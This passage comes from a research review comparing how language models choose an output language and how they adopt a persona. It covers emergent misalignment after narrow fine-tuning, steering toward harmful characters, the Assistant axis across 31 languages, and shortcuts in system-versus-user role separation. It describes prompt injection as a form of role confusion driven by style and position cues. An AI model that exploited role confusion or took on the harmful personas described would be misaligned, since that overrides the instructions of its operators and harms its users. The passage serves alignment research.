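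The content of the pages therefore mattered, but so did either the question-and-answer format or the phrasing of model-written text. The team suggests that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant role, and that training on text about villains is not enough to do this.

Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. Qwen 2.5 14B processed identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Since the answers were the same, the difference in the residual stream reflected how the model represented the speaker. Across four unrelated subject areas, these differences lay in substantially overlapping sets of directions. Removing the shared directions throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect.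 Adding the shared directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4 percent of answers. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so they may be necessary for learning from such data at all, not just for the harmful character.

The percentages in these studies are not comparable. Betley and colleagues measured rates of 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a set of 48. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and found that models with similar overall rates can behave very differently, so there are probably several harmful characters rather than one.

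### Language and persona point by point

In this table, a parallel is "measured" if experiments have tested the same thing for both languages and personas, and "suggestive" if the evidence for the two is of different kinds.

| Point of comparison | Language | Persona | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | English in many models | The Assistant | Suggestive |
| Steering | Directions and features change the language | Directions and features change the character | Measured |
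| Cues | Script, last word, grammar, earlier turns | Assigned role, topic and tone of the latest message | Suggestive |
| Course of a lapse | Often visible at a single token | Visible over a whole answer | Suggestive |
| Repair | Often possible with little training or by blocking a token | Possible with little training in some studies, disputed in others | Suggestive |

Models seem to return to English when something weakens the signal for another language. None of these experiments shows that chat models similarly return to the Assistant, the character they start out as. Strong steering away from the Assistant produces theatrical prose, and Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties models to the character only loosely. Random features almost never made aligned models misaligned, but those models were already in their default character. A fairer comparison would be to assign a model another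 role, disturb its residual stream at random and see whether it returns to the Assistant. The two defaults also have partly different origins. English dominates much pretraining text, while the Assistant comes from later training, although Lu and colleagues found that the Assistant axis already separates helpful people from other characters in models without that training.

Researchers have run the same kind of steering experiment on both sides of this comparison, with random vectors or features as controls. This is the firmest parallel, but as with register, it provides little evidence about whether the mechanism is shared. Nadaf applied one test for a shared mechanism, the angle between directions, to persona and style. The overlap between the two sets of directions was 0.182, on a scale where 1 means identical and chance would give about 0.002. Persona and style are thus largely distinct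 but not independent in that model.

None of these studies reports the angle between the Assistant Axis and a language axis, but one result hints at a connection. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) used a method related to the logit lens to see which words the axis promotes in Qwen3-32B. The Assistant end promoted words for assistance, and the other end mostly promoted Chinese literary terms. Steering this model away from the Assistant might therefore bring in Chinese words, much as steering towards informality brought in English slang, but the study does not report whether this happens.

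The cues for language and persona have less in common. A few Korean nouns can change the language of an answer, but nobody has identified an equally small cue for persona. Still, both choices depend on implicit cues as well as explicit ones. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (Nagao, Terao and colleagues, 2026) assigned personality traits, roles and styles of expression to models in dialogue. The role and the style also affected which personality a judge perceived, even when the prompt specified no traits. *OLA* tested which cue a model follows when cues for language conflict, but this study did not run a similar test for persona.

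Part of the apparent contrast between abrupt language switches and slow persona drift comes from how each is measured. A program can find the first Chinese character in an answer, whereas Lu and colleagues averaged the stream over each whole answer and then over up to 100 conversations, which can hide sudden changes. Language errors may also build up gradually, as the rise of the Chinese feature before a switch suggests. Tracking the Assistant Axis token by token within single conversations would show whether the difference is real.

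At first, these problems looked easy to repair. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the corrective data need not resemble the data that caused the problem. Language selection also improved after training on about a thousand pairs of answers.

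But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeatedly misaligned and realigned models and found that the rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. Some of the apparent repair may therefore have been a superficial change in the text. Nadaf tried three ways of editing a misaligned model's weights after training, and none removed the misalignment. Nie and colleagues had more success with language when they switched off neurons in a finished model. The edits and models differed, so these results don't establish that language is easier to repair.

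### The Assistant in other languages

Yoo and colleagues tested whether a model has the same Assistant in every language. They recomputed the axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages, using translated prompts, 30 roles and 50 questions. The cosine similarity with the English axis averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Each axis is the difference between two sets of answers in the same language, which should cancel out much of the general difference between Swahili and English.

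Sampling noise also lowers a cosine. Two independent English axes had a cosine of 0.969, and two Swahili axes had one of 0.886. A rough correction divides the measured value by the geometric mean of these two:

$$\frac{0.378}{\sqrt{0.969 \times 0.886}} \approx 0.41$$

Noise therefore explains little of the difference, but the model's weaker command of Swahili may explain more. In languages with little text on the web, the model fully played the assigned role in 37.9 percent of answers, compared with 82.4 percent in widely used languages. However, the trend remained when Yoo and colleagues included every answer, regardless of how well the model played the role. Translation errors could also contribute, because no native speakers checked the prompts.

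Chinese is an exception. It is among the most widely used languages on the web, but its axis had a cosine similarity of only 0.621 with the English axis. Yoo and colleagues suspect that training on politically sensitive topics has given the Chinese-speaking Assistant an element of rule-following that the English-speaking one lacks, but they could not test this without access to the training data.

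The differences affect activation capping. The model's average default state met the minimum that Lu and colleagues set for English when the model used English, but fell below it in all 30 other languages. The cap would therefore alter the model's normal behaviour in those languages, most strongly in the rarest ones. The language of the axis mattered less for plain steering. When Yoo and colleagues steered away from the Assistant in nine languages, each language's own axis raised the rate of harmful answers only 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis.

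Single traits also transfer between languages. *Personality Vector* (2025) added the weight changes from training a model on English dialogue to Korean and Chinese models, which shifted their personalities in the intended direction. Nagao and colleagues found broadly similar expressions of personality in English and Japanese dialogues. Yoo and colleagues cite work by Kim and Kang (2026) in which vectors for evil transferred better from widely used languages to rarer ones than the other way round. As with informality, the model seems to share much of its representation of persona across languages, but part of it depends on the language, and that part is larger for languages in which the model has seen less text.

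### Writing in a language and posing as its speaker

A model's output language and persona can vary independently. For example, a model can pose as a Korean speaker while writing in English. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) compared the effects of language and persona by giving eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 600 questions about problems with colleagues, friends, partners and relatives. In one condition, the models received and answered each question in one of 12 languages, and the researchers translated the answers into English. In the other, the models answered in English as a "native speaker" of that language.

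In a separate task, the models had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and a less direct approach such as mediation or compromise:

| Recommended action | English, no persona | English, as a native speaker | In the other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontation | 34.1% | 32.3% | 28.8% |
| Less direct approach | 52.0% | 53.4% | 57.6% |
| Withdrawal | 13.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% |

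The native-speaker persona lowered the rate of confrontation by 1.8 points, about a third of the 5.3-point drop from changing the language. Advice written under native-speaker personas also used more friendly and positive words, but it was less formal, less concrete and less attentive to the other person's feelings.

Translation could have caused some of this, because only one condition involved translated text. But when Won and Hu kept only the questions with the most faithful translations, the difference in confrontation had the same direction in all 12 languages. They did not ask real speakers what they would advise, so neither condition can be called more authentic. The result also complicates the idea of language as an output mode, because changing the language altered some of the recommendations as well as their form, even though the problem stayed the same.

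The values that models express change less. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two surveys of moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared the answers with those of people in both countries. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. The researchers then varied the language of the survey and whether the system prompt gave the model a Chinese or American persona.

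On the World Values Survey, the models were more similar to American respondents than to Chinese ones, by 0.30 in cosine similarity. Matching the survey's language to the respondents' nationality raised the similarity by 0.042, and matching the persona raised it by 0.038. On the other survey, both effects were under 0.02.

The effects of language and persona on the World Values Survey were nearly additive. Matching the language raised the similarity by about 0.045 when the persona also matched and by 0.039 when it did not. This is consistent with language and persona being separate components, but effects this small would probably look additive even if they were not separate.

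### Recognising who is speaking

A model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, with special markers showing where the system's instructions, the user's message or a tool's output begins. The model has to track these speaker roles to separate instructions it should follow from text it should only use as information. Research on speaker roles mostly concerns text that models read, whereas language confusion occurs in text that they write.

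In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to follow the system's instruction and treat the user's message only as input to that instruction. In one example, the system's instruction is to classify a question by whether its answer would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical. If the user then writes "What if humans could live forever?", the model should output "Hypothetical" rather than discuss immortality.

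The training helped, but the model had partly learned shortcuts. When the team swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the output hardly changed. The model had apparently learned which kinds of task usually come from the system and followed those, whichever message they appeared in. Adding swapped examples to the training data weakened this effect and raised scores on four tests of role separation from 33–90 percent to 72–96 percent.

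The model's other shortcut was to give special weight to whatever came closest to the beginning of the text. In one test, it followed the system's instruction every time, but adding a few general sentences before the instruction, such as a reminder to be accurate, reduced this to less than half the time. Adding the same sentences after the instruction had a much smaller effect. Putting blank tokens before the instruction or changing only the position numbers also weakened its effect, so the cause was the instruction's distance from the beginning, not the content of the added sentences.

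Wang, Jiang and colleagues argue that removing shortcuts one at a time will only lead to new ones, because the markers between roles are too weak a signal. They strengthened the signal by changing the position numbers the model receives with the tokens. If the system's part ends at position 8, the user's part normally begins at 9. They added a constant $d$ to every position in the user's part, so that it began at $9 + d$. The order within each part stayed the same, and the model distinguished the roles better.

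Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that the role a model assigns to a text depends more on the text's style than on its label. Surface cues also influence language choice, and in both cases a model may have learned a rule that seldom fails on its training data. The parallel is only suggestive, because no study has tested role assignment and language choice in the same model.

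Explicit labels seem to work better for language than for speaker roles. An instruction naming the language corrected nearly all the errors in *OLA*, while models often follow other cues over the markers for speaker roles. An instruction is ordinary text, whose meaning the model has learned from many examples. A role marker gets its meaning only from later training, where the style, position and type of task nearly always match the marker, so training puts little pressure on the model to rely on the marker itself.
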